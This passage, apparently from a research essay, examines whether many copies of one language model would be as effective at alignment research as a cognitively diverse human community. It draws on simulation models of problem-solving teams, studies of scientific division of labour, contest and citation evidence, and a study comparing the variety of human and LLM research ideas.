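Assuming independent failures favors the team with matching skills, because the second member may succeed with a skill that the first has just tried without success. If the two instead always fail together, their chance of success falls to 7% when one skill would help and 91% when all twenty would, and the weaker team with different skills wins at every level of difficulty. Copies of a language model are probably somewhere between these two cases.

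Diversity matters even more when the team defends against an attacker, because the team must stop every line of attack. Suppose each member has ten skills at a strength of 0.7. A team whose members all have the same ten skills stops an attack along two random lines about 20% of the time, compared with 49% if the members have different skills.

### Which conditions alignment research might meet

| Condition | Favours diversity | Favours ability | Source |
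|---|---|---|---|
| Values of similar answers | Nearly unrelated | Closely related, so skill carries over | Grim and colleagues |
| Range of available methods | Wide | Narrow | Grim and colleagues |
| Size of group | Large | Small | Grim and colleagues; Reijula and Kuorikoski |
| Way of working | Tournament | Relay | Grim and colleagues |
| Steps needed to exploit the problem's structure | Many | Few | Reijula and Kuorikoski |
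| Skills that would help | Few | Many | Geller and Misiurewicz |

Nobody has measured where alignment research belongs in this table, so placing it is a matter of judgement. Mayo-Wilson, in *Comments on “Expertise versus Diversity across Epistemic Landscapes”*, a response to Grim and colleagues, compares the difficulty to hiring explorers for the American West before anyone had mapped it. The right team depends on how rugged the land is, and the explorers are sent partly to find that out.

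Some alignment work looks smooth. When researchers tune a known method against a reliable score, small changes usually have small effects, and someone who has done it well on one model will probably do it well on the next. A strong model should be good at this, and many copies of it may be enough. Finding a way to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors looks less smooth. Perhaps few of the known approaches will work, and a method that succeeds on today's models could fail later for reasons that can't be seen in those models. Still, the problem is unlikely to resemble a ring of random numbers, since knowledge of machine learning surely helps.

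The size and organisation of the workforce also point towards diversity. Thousands of workers would be a large group, and research is closer to a tournament than to a relay, since many people try things at once and others build on the best results. But in some of these simulations, large groups close the gap only because each new top performer is a different solver, and more copies of one solver don't add variety in the same way. Red-teaming and looking for ways a safety measure could fail resemble the defence problem, where a shared weakness is especially harmful.

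The range of methods is harder to judge. Mayo-Wilson points out that people with similar education and training may use only a small part of the possible methods, so hiring more of them might widen the search less than a random draw does in the simulations. A laboratory also can't easily tell which workers are most able at the problems that matter. Geller and Misiurewicz prove that for a typical solver and any chosen levels of difficulty, another solver can be better at those levels and worse at all the rest. A model could therefore beat people on every problem that is hard enough to be a useful test and easy enough to mark, but be worse than them on harder problems.

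Like the theorem, these search models assume that solvers recognise a better answer when they reach it. *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity* (2025) objects that scientists may disagree about the value of an approach even when they have worked on the same approaches. This seems especially likely in alignment, where a method can look successful because the test was poor. If a group in a tournament misjudged which answer was best, everyone would start the next round from the wrong one, and a group that had searched widely could discard the right answer.

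## Why a research community should divide its effort

In the search simulations, a group explores more possible solutions when its members have different heuristics. But people who think alike can also do this if they work on different things. Philosophers of science have studied this division of cognitive labour since 1990, mostly by asking what would lead sensible scientists to choose the less promising of two methods. Their answers matter for copies of one model, which could in principle pursue many methods even if every copy ranked them in the same order.

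### Ten workers and two methods

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined chemists trying to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or guess and build models. Everyone agrees that crystallography gives each chemist the better chance, so everyone uses it. But only model-building would have worked, so they never find the structure.

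One of Kitcher's historical examples is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysical arguments seemed to show that no available force could move continents, but a few geologists, most notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory. Kitcher thinks geology benefited from their persistence, even if du Toit's choice was irrational given the evidence at the time.

Some arithmetic shows how large the benefit can be. Suppose exactly one of two methods is right, with a probability of 0.6 for the favourite and 0.4 for the other. Each worker on the right method has an independent one-half chance of success, and nobody on the wrong method can succeed. If *n* of ten workers use the favourite, the chance that somebody succeeds is

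0.6 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ) + 0.4 × (1 − 0.5¹⁰⁻ⁿ)

The last column of the table changes one assumption, so that all the workers on a method succeed or fail together.

| Workers on the favourite | Workers on the other method | Success if workers are independent | Success if workers on a method succeed or fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.599 | 0.300 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.799 | 0.500 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.945 | 0.500 |
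| 6 | 4 | 0.966 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.969 | 0.500 |

When workers are independent, the tenth worker on the favoured method raises the community's chance of success by less than a tenth of a percentage point, because the other nine will almost certainly find the answer if the method is right. The same worker would add 20 percentage points as the first to try the other method. Moving that worker therefore improves the community's chance unless the favoured method is more than 512 times as likely to be right. But a worker who only wants to find the answer personally should stay, because their chance of finding it is 0.3 on the favoured method and 0.2 on the other.

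In Kitcher's general solution for cases like this one, the best number of workers on the favourite is (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂)/2k. N is the total number of workers, p₁ and p₂ are the two methods' chances of success with unlimited effort, and k measures how quickly a method approaches that chance as workers are added. Here k is ln 2, and the formula gives 5.3.

If workers on the same method succeed or fail together, one worker on each method is as likely to succeed as ten. Dividing the workers between methods still raises the chance of success from 0.3 to 0.5, but no division can raise it further. Ten independent people all using the favourite method have a higher chance, 0.599. Copies are unlikely to match each other so completely, so suppose instead that the workers on each method share a single result with probability *c* and otherwise work independently. Five copies on each method are then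 more likely to succeed than ten independent people on the favourite, unless *c* is above about 0.79.

Dividing a workforce can also be a mistake. Suppose ten workers have two methods to choose from, and neither method can succeed with fewer than six workers. Putting five on each guarantees failure, while putting all ten on the favourite could give them up to a 0.6 chance of success. Kitcher models this with a second kind of curve, on which a method's chance of success rises slowly until it has a critical mass of workers. He finds that everyone should use the better method when the workforce is too small to exhaust the gains from adding workers to even one method.

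Kitcher shows that the stakes also matter when a community chooses between two rival theories. Suppose that having everyone back the true theory from the start is worth 1, having everyone back the false one is worth −1, and settling the dispute later by pursuing both is worth 0.5. If the theories have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 of being true, and there are enough workers to give both a full trial, dividing the work is better only if a true theory has more than a 40% chance of overcoming its current problems.

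### How credit spreads people out

Scientists do sometimes choose the unpopular method, and Kitcher argues that they do so to get credit. Suppose the community gives a prize to whoever finds the answer, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to find it. A crowded method is then less attractive, because each person using it gets a smaller share of its chance of success.

In the ten-worker example, the first person to leave the favoured method raises their chance of winning the prize from 6% to 20%. Others follow until six workers are on the favoured method and four on the other, at which point nobody gains by switching. Workers pursuing the prize for themselves thus give the community a 96.6% chance of success, almost as high as a planner could achieve.

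Michael Strevens applied similar reasoning to the priority rule, under which the first person to make a discovery gets the credit and those close behind get almost none. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), he treats any scheme of scientific rewards as a way to allocate resources among research programmes, and argues that the priority rule allocates them especially efficiently.

Prize-seeking can fail to divide effort in a large community. Suppose 100 prize-seekers all work on the favourite, the odds are again 0.6 and 0.4, and a method needs 30 workers to reach its full potential and achieves very little with only a few. On Kitcher's second curve, one person who switches to the other method has about a 0.13% chance of the prize, compared with 0.6% for staying, so nobody switches. If six people switch together, each has about a 0.69% chance, and others then have a reason to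 join them. Kitcher therefore sees some value in laboratory directors who can move a whole group at once.

These results also depend on the assumption that scientists know how promising each method is and how many people are working on it. Kitcher accepts that this is an idealisation. Michael Weisberg writes on the University of Pennsylvania's *Division of Cognitive Labor* page that when he and Ryan Muldoon slightly weakened two key assumptions, the models behaved so differently that they no longer supported the claims made for the priority rule.

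### Followers and mavericks

Most fields offer far more than two methods, and researchers discover which are promising as they go. In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg and Muldoon (2009) represented a field like this as a grid of 10,201 squares. Each square is an approach, defined as a combination of question, instruments, analysis and background theory, and neighbouring squares are similar approaches. Most of the grid is worthless, but two hills contain the approaches that would produce significant results.

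Researchers start at random places in the worthless area and move one square at a time. "Controls" ignore everyone else and climb when they find a slope. "Followers" move to the best neighbouring square that somebody has already visited, while "mavericks" prefer unvisited squares.

In the published results, 400 followers found 17% of the significant approaches before they stalled, and 400 mavericks found 90% within 200 rounds. Adding ten mavericks to the 400 followers raised the followers' share from 17% to 28%. Ten mavericks added less to a smaller group of followers, so Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that mavericks helped followers get unstuck. They assumed that mavericks cost more, and so recommended a community of many followers and a few mavericks.

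*Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson, 2015) found that much of this came from coding errors in the program. On flat ground the controls stood still 98% of the time. The follower rule used "greater than or equal to" where it should have used "greater than", so a lone follower would step onto a new square, step back and repeat this forever. This error helps explain why followers did better when other agents were present.

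With the errors fixed, 100 controls found 67% of the significant approaches in 200 rounds, compared with 37% for mavericks and 23% for followers. The mavericks also no longer helped the followers. Adding 50 mavericks to 100 followers reduced the share that the followers found themselves from 23% to 21%, and all of the group's improvement came from the mavericks' own discoveries.

Alexander and colleagues then tested a "swarm" in which every researcher uses the same rule. In one version, each researcher veers away from the nearest neighbour and occasionally guesses the direction of the nearest peak. A swarm of 100 typically found both peaks in 37 rounds, while 100 mavericks took 54. The swarm has no cognitive diversity, but its members work on different things, which Alexander and colleagues call epistemic coordination.

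This suggests that copies of one model could all use the same rule and still stay apart if each can see what the others are doing. However, the swarm's groups start in scattered places, and copies with the same prompt may all start in the same place.

Johanna Thoma repaired the case for mixed communities in a different way in *The Epistemic Division of Labor Revisited* (2014). Thoma objected that in Weisberg and Muldoon's model, "followers" mostly repeat other people's work, which earns them nothing, and researchers are implausibly short-sighted. In Thoma's version, nobody deliberately repeats finished work. "Explorers" move far away from what others have done, and "extractors" take the untried approach closest to the best discovery they can see.

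When researchers could see and move only one square away, groups of only explorers did best. Once the range reached three squares, mixed groups did best, and their advantage grew with the range up to ten squares, the longest Thoma tested short of the whole grid. Mixed groups also progressed more reliably. After 150 rounds at a range of ten, the standard deviation of the share found was 12.5 percentage points for extractors alone and 3.1 for groups with 40% explorers. When researchers could see and move across the whole grid, mixed groups still did best, but progress slowed because extractors neglected the lower hill once somebody had found the higher one.

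Copies of a language model probably resemble Thoma's long-range researchers, because one copy can read about almost any approach and switch to it quickly. If so, a laboratory has more to gain from mixing the two roles, but it also has reason to worry that the copies will all choose the same approach.

But exploring puts the individual researcher at a disadvantage. Thoma found that extractors were more than four times as productive as explorers at a range of ten. Thoma suggests that people explore anyway because of grants for novel work, prestige and the thrill of doing something new.

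All these results depend on the shape of the landscape. Alexander and colleagues also tried landscapes in which an approach consists of many yes-or-no beliefs, and the value of each belief depends on the others. When those values were random, copying others' improvements made almost no difference to the final result. A change that helps one researcher may not help another who holds different background beliefs. Copies of one model presumably share most of those beliefs, so they should have this problem less often.

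In *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, Pöyhönen (2016) extended the landscape model and found that cognitive diversity and learning from others helped only when problems were hard enough.

### When researchers hear too much

A community that begins with several methods may still give up on a good one too soon. Zollman (2007), in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, simulated scientists who choose between methods and learn from their own results and those of the colleagues they are linked to. In some settings, the community was more reliable but slower to agree when its members knew less about one another's results.

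In a simple example, a familiar method works half the time, and a new one works either 60% or 40% of the time. Ten researchers each think there is a 55% chance that the new method is the better one, and they keep trying it as long as that estimate stays above 50%. The new method actually works 60% of the time.

Suppose ten researchers each try the method once per round and share every result. If fewer than five of the first ten trials succeed, all ten drop the method and never learn that they were unlucky, because nobody tries it again. The chance of this in the first round alone is 17%. If they share nothing, each researcher drops the method once their own failures outnumber their successes. About two in three eventually do, but the chance that all ten do is under 2%. Withholding results therefore almost always keeps at least one researcher using the method, but it leaves most of them wrong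 about it, so the community does best if researchers eventually share their results.

Zollman called this goal transient diversity. *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2009) uses the cause of stomach ulcers as its historical example. A large study in 1954 found no bacteria in patients' stomachs, and most researchers abandoned the bacterial explanation for decades, although it turned out to be right for most ulcers. Zollman's model shows two ways to keep researchers working on such an idea for long enough. A community can limit how much its members hear about each other's results, or some members can start with extreme beliefs that take a lot of evidence to change. Doing both is worse than doing either alone, because the stubborn members hear too little to change their minds and the community never agrees.

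Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor tested the case for sparse communication over a wider range of settings in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017). They found that it holds in only a small part of that range, where learning is hard because there are few researchers, little data in each round or very little difference between the methods. Likewise, in the example above, the chance that the fully connected group drops the better method in the first round falls from 17% to about 2% if each researcher runs ten trials per round instead of one.

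More copies can reduce the need to limit communication, provided that they produce more independent data. Ten thousand copies repeating one flawed experiment would produce plenty of data but could still all abandon a good method. A community can't easily tell whether its problem is one of the hard ones where communicating less helps, so that advice is difficult to apply. The broader advice to try several options before settling on one depends much less on how the community is modeled.

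### Copies without a coordinator, and with one

Kitcher introduced the problem of how to divide scientific effort by imagining a "philosopher-monarch" who completely controls the scientific workforce and judges the merits of theories without error. A laboratory that runs thousands of copies of one model has much of the monarch's control but can still misjudge theories.

Without a coordinator, copies look worse than people. If the ten workers choosing between two methods are people who weigh the evidence differently, and each has an independent 30% chance of preferring the less likely method, their chance of success averages 0.91 without any planning or prizes. Copies that all prefer the more likely method have a 0.599 chance, which rises only to about 0.64 if random sampling sends each copy to the other method 2% of the time. Kitcher remarks that the monarch would want some scientists to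 be less clear-headed about which theory is ahead. Copies with the same beliefs lack the disagreements that lead some people in a human field to work on the less likely theory.

A coordinator can change this by telling five copies to use each method. Human science also has coordinators. Viola (2015) argues in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* that the spread of effort depends partly on institutions, not only on an invisible hand. But a funder that wants more work on an unpopular method has to find people able and willing to do it. Those people may need years to retrain, and if the method fails, they may have little to show their next employer.

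Copies don't need career credit, so a coordinator can get them to explore without offering a prize. It can move thirty of them to a new method on the same day, which avoids the problem that keeps Kitcher's 100 prize-seekers on the favoured method. It can also keep the groups from seeing one another's early results, then let them share everything. The coordinator can end work on a method after a fair trial, whereas a person who has defended a theory for twenty years may never give it up.

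This advantage is still theoretical. A copy told to pursue an unlikely method may still share the other copies' low estimate of its chances, so it may give up early or drift back towards the favourite. Anthropic's trial with nine copies offers some evidence about how well assigned directions work. Central control also has a drawback that the two-method example leaves out. If the only coordinator overlooks a method, no copy works on it, whereas human researchers may find another funder.

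An equal division between the two methods succeeds with a probability of 0.969 whichever is more likely to be right, so the coordinator needs to know that both exist but doesn't need to judge their merits very well. If there is a 30% chance that the right method is a third one nobody has listed, even the best division of ten independent workers succeeds only about 68% of the time. Improving on that requires a person or a copy of the model to think of the missing method.

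## Evidence from human science on varied approaches and discovery

When a company's scientists can't think of the method a problem needs, the company can publish the problem and ask outsiders to solve it. InnoCentive, which grew out of the drug maker Eli Lilly, began running such contests in 2001. They come closer than any simulation to testing the premise that success on open problems depends on the spread of approaches as well as on ability. Hong and Page assumed that someone can make progress where the others are stuck, and contest records show how often that happens and who tends to do it.

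### Problems that insiders had failed to solve

*Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) studied 166 problems from the laboratories of 26 firms. The firms' own scientists had already tried to solve most of them, sometimes for years. InnoCentive sent the problems to a network that grew to 80,000 people. On average, about 240 people read the details of a problem and ten submitted solutions. The firms judged the entries without knowing who had written them and paid prizes for 49 of the problems, or 29.5%.

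In one case, a laboratory couldn't work out what a particular pathology meant for the toxicity of a substance, even after consulting outside specialists. A protein crystallographer solved the problem with methods common in crystallography. In another, a firm wanted a food-grade polymer delivery system and accepted four solutions that used different scientific mechanisms. The solvers were an aerospace physicist, the owner of a small agricultural business, a specialist in delivering drugs through the skin, and an industrial scientist.

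To find out whether such cases were typical, Jeppesen and Lakhani surveyed the 993 people who had submitted solutions. Of these, 320 replied in full, including 39 winners. Each respondent rated the problem from 1 (inside their field of expertise) to 7 (outside it). Each additional point was associated with a 3.3% increase in the odds of winning, after adjusting for effort, familiarity with similar problems and who chose to enter.

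The effect is small, and the evidence for it is fairly weak. The standard error is about half the size of the effect. When Jeppesen and Lakhani left out the 36 respondents who had worked in teams, the result was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.11). The winners also rated their distance from the problem after they had won, which could have influenced their answers. Effort was much more clearly related to success. Winners reported spending an average of 112 hours on their solutions, compared with 33 for the others.

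Jeppesen and Lakhani also found that women were more likely to win, by an estimated 23.4%. They treat being a woman as a sign of being outside the scientific establishment, where people may see problems differently. But they suggest that women may have entered only when they were very confident of their solutions, and the survey included only seven female winners. The result is weak evidence about cognitive diversity, which they did not measure directly.

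Solvers chose which problems to enter, and people who thought their knowledge was irrelevant presumably stayed away. Jeppesen and Lakhani therefore warn against concluding that firms should recruit experts from the most distant fields. They suspect that beyond some point, distance would become a disadvantage.

The choice of problems matters even more. Firms had no reason to publish problems that their own chemists could solve, so the contests mostly contain cases where the home field's usual methods had already failed. We therefore can't infer from them how often outsiders do better than insiders in general. Outsiders sometimes solved problems that insiders couldn't, but in about seven cases out of ten nobody in the network produced an acceptable answer.

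About 72% of winners said that their solution was based partly or entirely on one that they or someone else had already developed. Winners also tended to list fewer scientific interests than other entrants, though the evidence for this is weak too. The typical successful outsider seems to have been a specialist in another field who recognised a use for a familiar tool.

### Unusual combinations and heavily cited papers

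Citation records cover far more of science than contests do, but researchers who use them usually measure how unusual the combination of knowledge is within a single paper, which is a different kind of diversity.

Uzzi et al. (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, examined 17.9 million papers. For every pair of works in a paper's reference list, they compared how often the two works' journals were cited together with how often they would be if citations were shuffled at random. They classed a paper as highly conventional if its median pair was more common, relative to chance, than the median pair in a typical paper. They classed it as having some novelty if its pair at the tenth percentile, near its most unusual, was rarer than chance.

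The outcome was whether a paper became a "hit", meaning that it was among the most cited 5% after eight years. For papers published between 1990 and 2000, the number of hits per 100 papers was:

| | Some novel pairs | No novelty by this measure |
|---|---|---|
| Highly conventional overall | 9.11 | 5.82 |
| Less conventional overall | 5.33 | 2.05 |

The most successful papers combined mostly familiar knowledge with a little that was unusual, though even in this category 91 papers in 100 weren't hits. Novel papers that lacked a conventional base did slightly worse than conventional papers that lacked novelty. Simulations by Grim and colleagues gave a similar result, in that the strongest relay groups contained mostly experts and one or two random members, but a paper's references and a group's members are very different things.

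Uzzi et al. also found novel pairs in 49.7% of papers by three or more authors, compared with 36.1% of single-author papers. This may be because teams bring more kinds of knowledge to a project, or because projects that need several kinds of knowledge attract teams.

Shi and Evans (2023), in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, built a statistical model to predict which topics and which cited journals would appear together in the next year's papers. They counted a paper as surprising, and therefore novel, if the model had given its combination a low probability. They applied this method to biomedical papers, physics papers and American patents, and defined a hit as a paper in the most cited 10% of its year.

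Among biomedical papers, those with the most surprising combinations of topics were twice as likely as a random paper to be hits, and those with the most surprising combinations of journals were four times as likely. Papers that were extremely surprising in both ways were about five times as likely, so nearly half of them were hits.

Shi and Evans then examined three possible sources of the surprise: a single author who had worked in several fields, a team that brought together people from different fields, and authors who published in a field far from their own. They call the third an expedition. The chance of a hit rose with all three but most steeply with expeditions, and papers from the most unusual expeditions were 3.5 times as likely as a random paper to be hits. Physics showed the same pattern, but expeditions had no significant relationship with success in patents.

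Like the InnoCentive contests, this suggests that variety is most useful when someone brings an approach to people who don't already have it. A mixed team may help less if its members all end up using the field's usual approach.

*Long-Distance Interdisciplinarity Leads to Higher Scientific Impact* supports the same general conclusion as Shi and Evans but describes earlier results as conflicting. In Dutch physics, for example, interdisciplinary programmes had less impact than programmes at the core of the subject, though the gap narrowed when researchers used relative measures of impact.

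### What citations and published papers leave out

Citations measure attention, and a false or trivial paper can attract a lot of it. *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs* notes that citation counts also depend on the field and on social and institutional conditions. A paper that connects two fields has two audiences that might cite it, so it could collect more citations without being better.

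Results can depend on whether success is measured by citations or prizes. Shi and Evans found that papers behind Nobel prizes had unusual combinations of topics but less surprising combinations of journals than average. They think prize committees undervalue work that crosses fields. Another explanation may be that citation counts overvalue it, and their data can't show which is right.

Some evidence comes from expert judgement on a website where scientists recommend and label papers. Experts were especially likely to label a paper a "new finding" if it combined unusual topics. They were more likely to apply "controversial", "interesting hypothesis" or "technical advance" to papers that cited unusual combinations of journals. So these measures of surprise correspond to something working scientists notice. But none of these labels means a paper is correct, and a paper can overturn a central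 idea in its field while citing an ordinary set of journals.

Selection bias is a bigger problem. Uzzi et al. and Shi and Evans could study only papers that had passed peer review, and an outsider's weak paper may be much less likely to pass than an insider's. Suppose half of ordinary research attempts are published. If published expeditions are 3.5 times as likely to be hits as ordinary papers, they produce more hits per attempt only if more than one expedition in seven is published. Nobody knows what share of expeditions are published, because failed ones leave no papers.

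Shi and Evans expect that the impact of surprising papers depends partly on the scepticism those papers overcame in review. They also say that researchers have not yet tested whether expeditions into other fields cause advances. More capable or better-funded scientists may simply be more willing to leave their own fields.

### Why most scientists choose safe questions

Most scientists avoid unusual work, even though it attracts so much attention. To find out why, Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013) studied biomedical chemistry in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*. They turned about 6.5 million article abstracts into a network in which two chemicals are linked if the same article deals with both. Each new article can repeat a known link, connect two known chemicals for the first time or introduce a new chemical.

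Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8% of the links between chemicals in published articles repeated known ones. Another 12.4% connected known chemicals for the first time, and 1.8% involved a new chemical. These shares barely changed, even though there were 22 times as many untried links between known chemicals as known links in 1983, and 188 times as many in 2008. Most of the untried links were surely worthless, but Foster and colleagues argue that scientists still weren't taking full advantage of the rest.

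They then sorted whole articles by their most adventurous element and asked how often a risky project would have to succeed to earn as many citations, on average, as a safe one.

| Type of project | Average citations if published | Success rate needed, relative to a safe project |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats known links only | 8.38 | 100% |
| At least one new link, no new chemical | 11.00 | 76% |
| At least one new chemical | 12.90 | 65% |

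If safe projects succeed eight times in ten, projects that test a new link need to succeed about six times in ten to earn as many citations on average. Foster and colleagues think it unlikely that risky projects do so well, and conclude that a scientist who wants citations should usually choose safe ones. Their judgement is plausible, but they couldn't observe the projects that failed.

Some scientists take risks anyway. Winners of 137 scientific prizes introduced new chemicals more often than other scientists did, and Foster and colleagues think the hope of extraordinary success best explains how much risk scientists take. This also complicates Kitcher's argument that the pursuit of credit spreads scientists across methods. Prizes may encourage some scientists to explore, but the everyday need to publish seems to lead most of them back to familiar questions.

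The study appeared in the *American Sociological Review* in 2015. According to UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015), Evans proposed rewarding whole groups, as Bell Labs once did, or funding scientists independently of particular projects so they can spread risk across their own work.

A group might want more risk than its members do. Suppose a safe project produces a paper 80% of the time and a breakthrough 0.1% of the time, while a risky project produces a paper 30% of the time and a breakthrough 1% of the time. Someone who needs papers to keep a job should choose the safe project. But if a hundred people work on separate safe projects, they have about a 10% chance of at least one breakthrough, compared with about 63% if they work on separate risky ones.

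The benefit disappears if all hundred take the same risk, because they then succeed or fail together. A laboratory that tells copies of a model to take risks therefore also needs them to take different risks.

A human field contains many people who could explore unusual questions, but most published work in biomedical chemistry didn't explore them. These percentages may not carry over to alignment research, which is younger and has fewer established results to repeat. They are still a reason not to assume that a thousand people will pursue close to a thousand approaches.

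### Independent teams and findings that replicate

Replication is a more demanding outcome than citation, and variety may help with it in a different way. In *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019) checked 51,292 published claims that a drug raises or lowers a particular gene's expression against the results of LINCS L1000, a programme in which robots tested thousands of compounds on human cells. A claim counted as replicated if the robotic tests showed an effect in the same direction, which would happen about half the time by chance.

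Among effects that held across the robots' experimental conditions, claims with little support, nearly all of which had only one supporting paper, replicated 19% more often than expected by chance. Claims with about seven supporting papers replicated 45.5% more often than chance. Danchev and colleagues then measured how much the supporting papers overlapped for each of 2,493 claims backed by several papers. They also measured centralisation, which is high when a few authors wrote most of the papers about a claim.

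| Feature of the papers about a claim | Odds ratio for replication | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Different authors | 6.31 | 4.07 to 9.79 |
| Different methods | 6.30 | 3.44 to 11.53 |
| Different references | 5.53 | 2.58 to 11.84 |
| Centralisation | 0.36 | 0.27 to 0.48 |

Each odds ratio compares claims with the highest value of a feature in the sample to those with the lowest, without accounting for the other features. If the claims with the most similar methods replicated half the time, an odds ratio of 6.3 would mean those with the most varied methods replicated about 86% of the time. Most claims fall between these extremes, so the difference between two claims is usually smaller.

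It is hard to tell which kind of independence matters. When Danchev and colleagues put all the features into one statistical model, centralisation and the amount of support largely accounted for the effects of the other features. Separate teams also tend to use different methods and cite different work, so the data can't isolate the value of different methods. This matters for copies of one AI model, because a laboratory can assign them different methods much more easily than it can make their judgements independent.

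Papers that shared an author agreed about the direction of an effect 98.9% of the time, compared with 88.9% for papers that shared none. Wide agreement within a centralised group can therefore be weaker evidence than it seems. Danchev and colleagues estimate that a claim with wide support from a centralised community is only about as likely to replicate as a claim from a single paper.

It is uncertain whether the teams' independence makes results replicate more often, because a strong effect that is easy to detect might both attract many separate teams and replicate more often. Danchev and colleagues partly addressed this problem by adjusting for how much each effect varied between the robots' experiments. Replication also doesn't prove that a result is true, because everyone can repeat the same mistake. *Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework*, a theoretical analysis, argues that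 a result can be confirmed many times while a scientific community still fails to converge on the truth.

These findings are mainly about reliability, so they give more support to the separate worry that copies might share errors than to the premise about discovery. A community could check its results very well and still never think of the method it needs.

### Scientists who adopt AI tools

In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, 2026), Hao, Xu, Li and Evans studied what happens when human scientists use AI. They trained a language model to identify papers that used AI methods, from older forms of machine learning to recent generative models, and applied it to 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences.

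Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations, and became research project leaders 1.37 years earlier. But AI-assisted research covered a 4.63% smaller range of topics than other research, and follow-up work involved 22% less engagement between scientists. Hao and colleagues suggest that AI draws people towards established questions with plenty of data.

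This study is observational, and scientists who adopt new tools early may have been more productive to begin with. The narrowing is also small compared with the gains in output. A smaller range of topics doesn't necessarily mean fewer discoveries, because some of the topics that AI users neglect may not be worth studying.

The results are only indirectly relevant to a workforce of copies. In this study, people chose the questions and AI helped with the work, often as a data-analysis tool that could not have proposed a research project. The narrowing therefore can't show how similar the ideas of several copies of a language model would be. At most it suggests that powerful tools can draw researchers towards questions where progress is easy to measure. Copies might also favour such questions if a laboratory rewards them for improving a score, and so might the people who assign their work.

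### How much support the first premise has

None of these studies compares groups of equal size and ability that differ in cognitive diversity. The closest is an earlier paper on broadcast problems by Lakhani, Jeppesen and colleagues (2007), which found that success was associated with attracting specialists who had diverse scientific interests. But variety is hard to separate from the number of attempts. In Jeppesen and Lakhani's data, solved problems attracted an average of 16.8 submitted solutions, and unsolved ones 7.0. More attempts could have raised the chance of success, or easier problems could have attracted more people.

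The studies also aren't entirely independent. Evans is an author of four of them, and Shi and Evans used data on prize-winning papers that Foster and colleagues had collected. By the standard that Danchev and colleagues propose, agreement among these four studies should count for less than agreement among studies by four separate teams. Still, two other teams, Uzzi et al. and Jeppesen and Lakhani, worked separately with different data and also found an advantage for unusual approaches.

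The evidence moderately supports a limited form of the premise. When the usual methods have failed, somebody with a different and relevant method can sometimes succeed, so a group that includes such people has an advantage. The evidence gives much less support to the idea that variety matters more than ability. Most of the contest entrants who answered Jeppesen and Lakhani's survey had doctorates, and the winners worked much longer on their solutions than the others did. The papers most likely to become hits also drew mostly on conventional knowledge in their references.

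The case is strongest for problems with a clear test of success. InnoCentive's clients specified what a solution had to achieve before anyone began work. Some alignment problems can be set up this way, such as finding an input that makes a model break a stated rule. For others, such as deciding whether a training method will stay safe in a much more capable system, people might not recognise the right answer if an outsider proposed it.

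Human outsiders are useful partly because no specialist can learn every field. The toxicologists in the contest presumably didn't know enough crystallography to see that it could help them. A language model's training covers both subjects, but the model would still have to make the connection to crystallography when given a toxicology problem.

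## How similar the research ideas of one model are

In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) gave nine models the earlier papers that human researchers appeared to have built on, and asked for new ideas. Depending on the model, between 47% and 64% of the ideas aimed to connect previously separate literatures, methods or bodies of evidence, compared with 12% of the human ideas. The models' ideas were also less varied overall, which supports the premise that copies of one model would produce a narrower range of ideas than the same number of people. However, the people and the models weren't doing quite the same task.

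### Nine models and 11,683 reading lists

Chen and colleagues started from 11,683 published papers, about half from the conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS and half from the journal *Nature Communications*. For each paper, a language model extracted the main idea and picked the earlier works that most directly shaped it, usually about six. The nine models then saw the titles and abstracts of those earlier works, but not the paper itself, and each proposed one idea.

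GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model, gave every idea one of seven motive labels and one of seven method labels. The motive is the kind of gap that makes the work worth doing, such as a contradiction, a missing explanation, a lack of evidence or a risk of failure. Methods include a formal derivation, a systematic measurement and a new tool. Chen and colleagues report normalized entropy, which is idea entropy divided by its maximum (log₂ 7, or 2.81 bits), so 1 means the ideas are spread evenly over all seven labels.

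| | Human papers | Nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Normalized entropy of motives | 0.926 | 0.550 to 0.758 |
| Equivalent number of equally used motives | 6.1 | 2.9 to 4.4 |
| Motive is to bridge separate work | 12.1% | 47.1% to 64.2% |
| Normalized entropy of methods | 0.920 | 0.723 to 0.879 |
| Equivalent number of equally used methods | 6.0 | 4.1 to 5.5 |
| Method is synthesis or unification | 5.1% | 22.5% to 38.7% |

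The models' ideas differ from the human papers much more in motives than in methods. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest to the human papers on motives, but about 35% of its labels would have to change to match them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest on methods, where 21% would have to change. In both the GPT-OSS and Qwen3 families, the larger of the two models had less varied motives than the smaller one. Laboratories now have stronger models than the nine tested, and those might do better.

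To look for differences the labels did not capture, Chen and colleagues reduced each idea from the human papers and two of the models to one sentence and looked at its main verb. The main verb was "integrate" in 34% of the two models' ideas and 2% of the human ones, and "replace" in 1% of the models' ideas and 9% of the human ones. The human papers more often changed one specific part of an existing method, while the models tended to combine a popular technique with something related.

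The gap in variety between the human papers and the models is larger in the machine-learning half of the data, which is more relevant to alignment. The human papers there used the equivalent of 6.4 motives, and the models used between 2.1 and 3.9. Bridging was the motive for 14% of the human ideas and 59% to 82% of the models' ideas. In the *Nature Communications* half, the human papers were less varied, and some models came fairly close to that level of variety.

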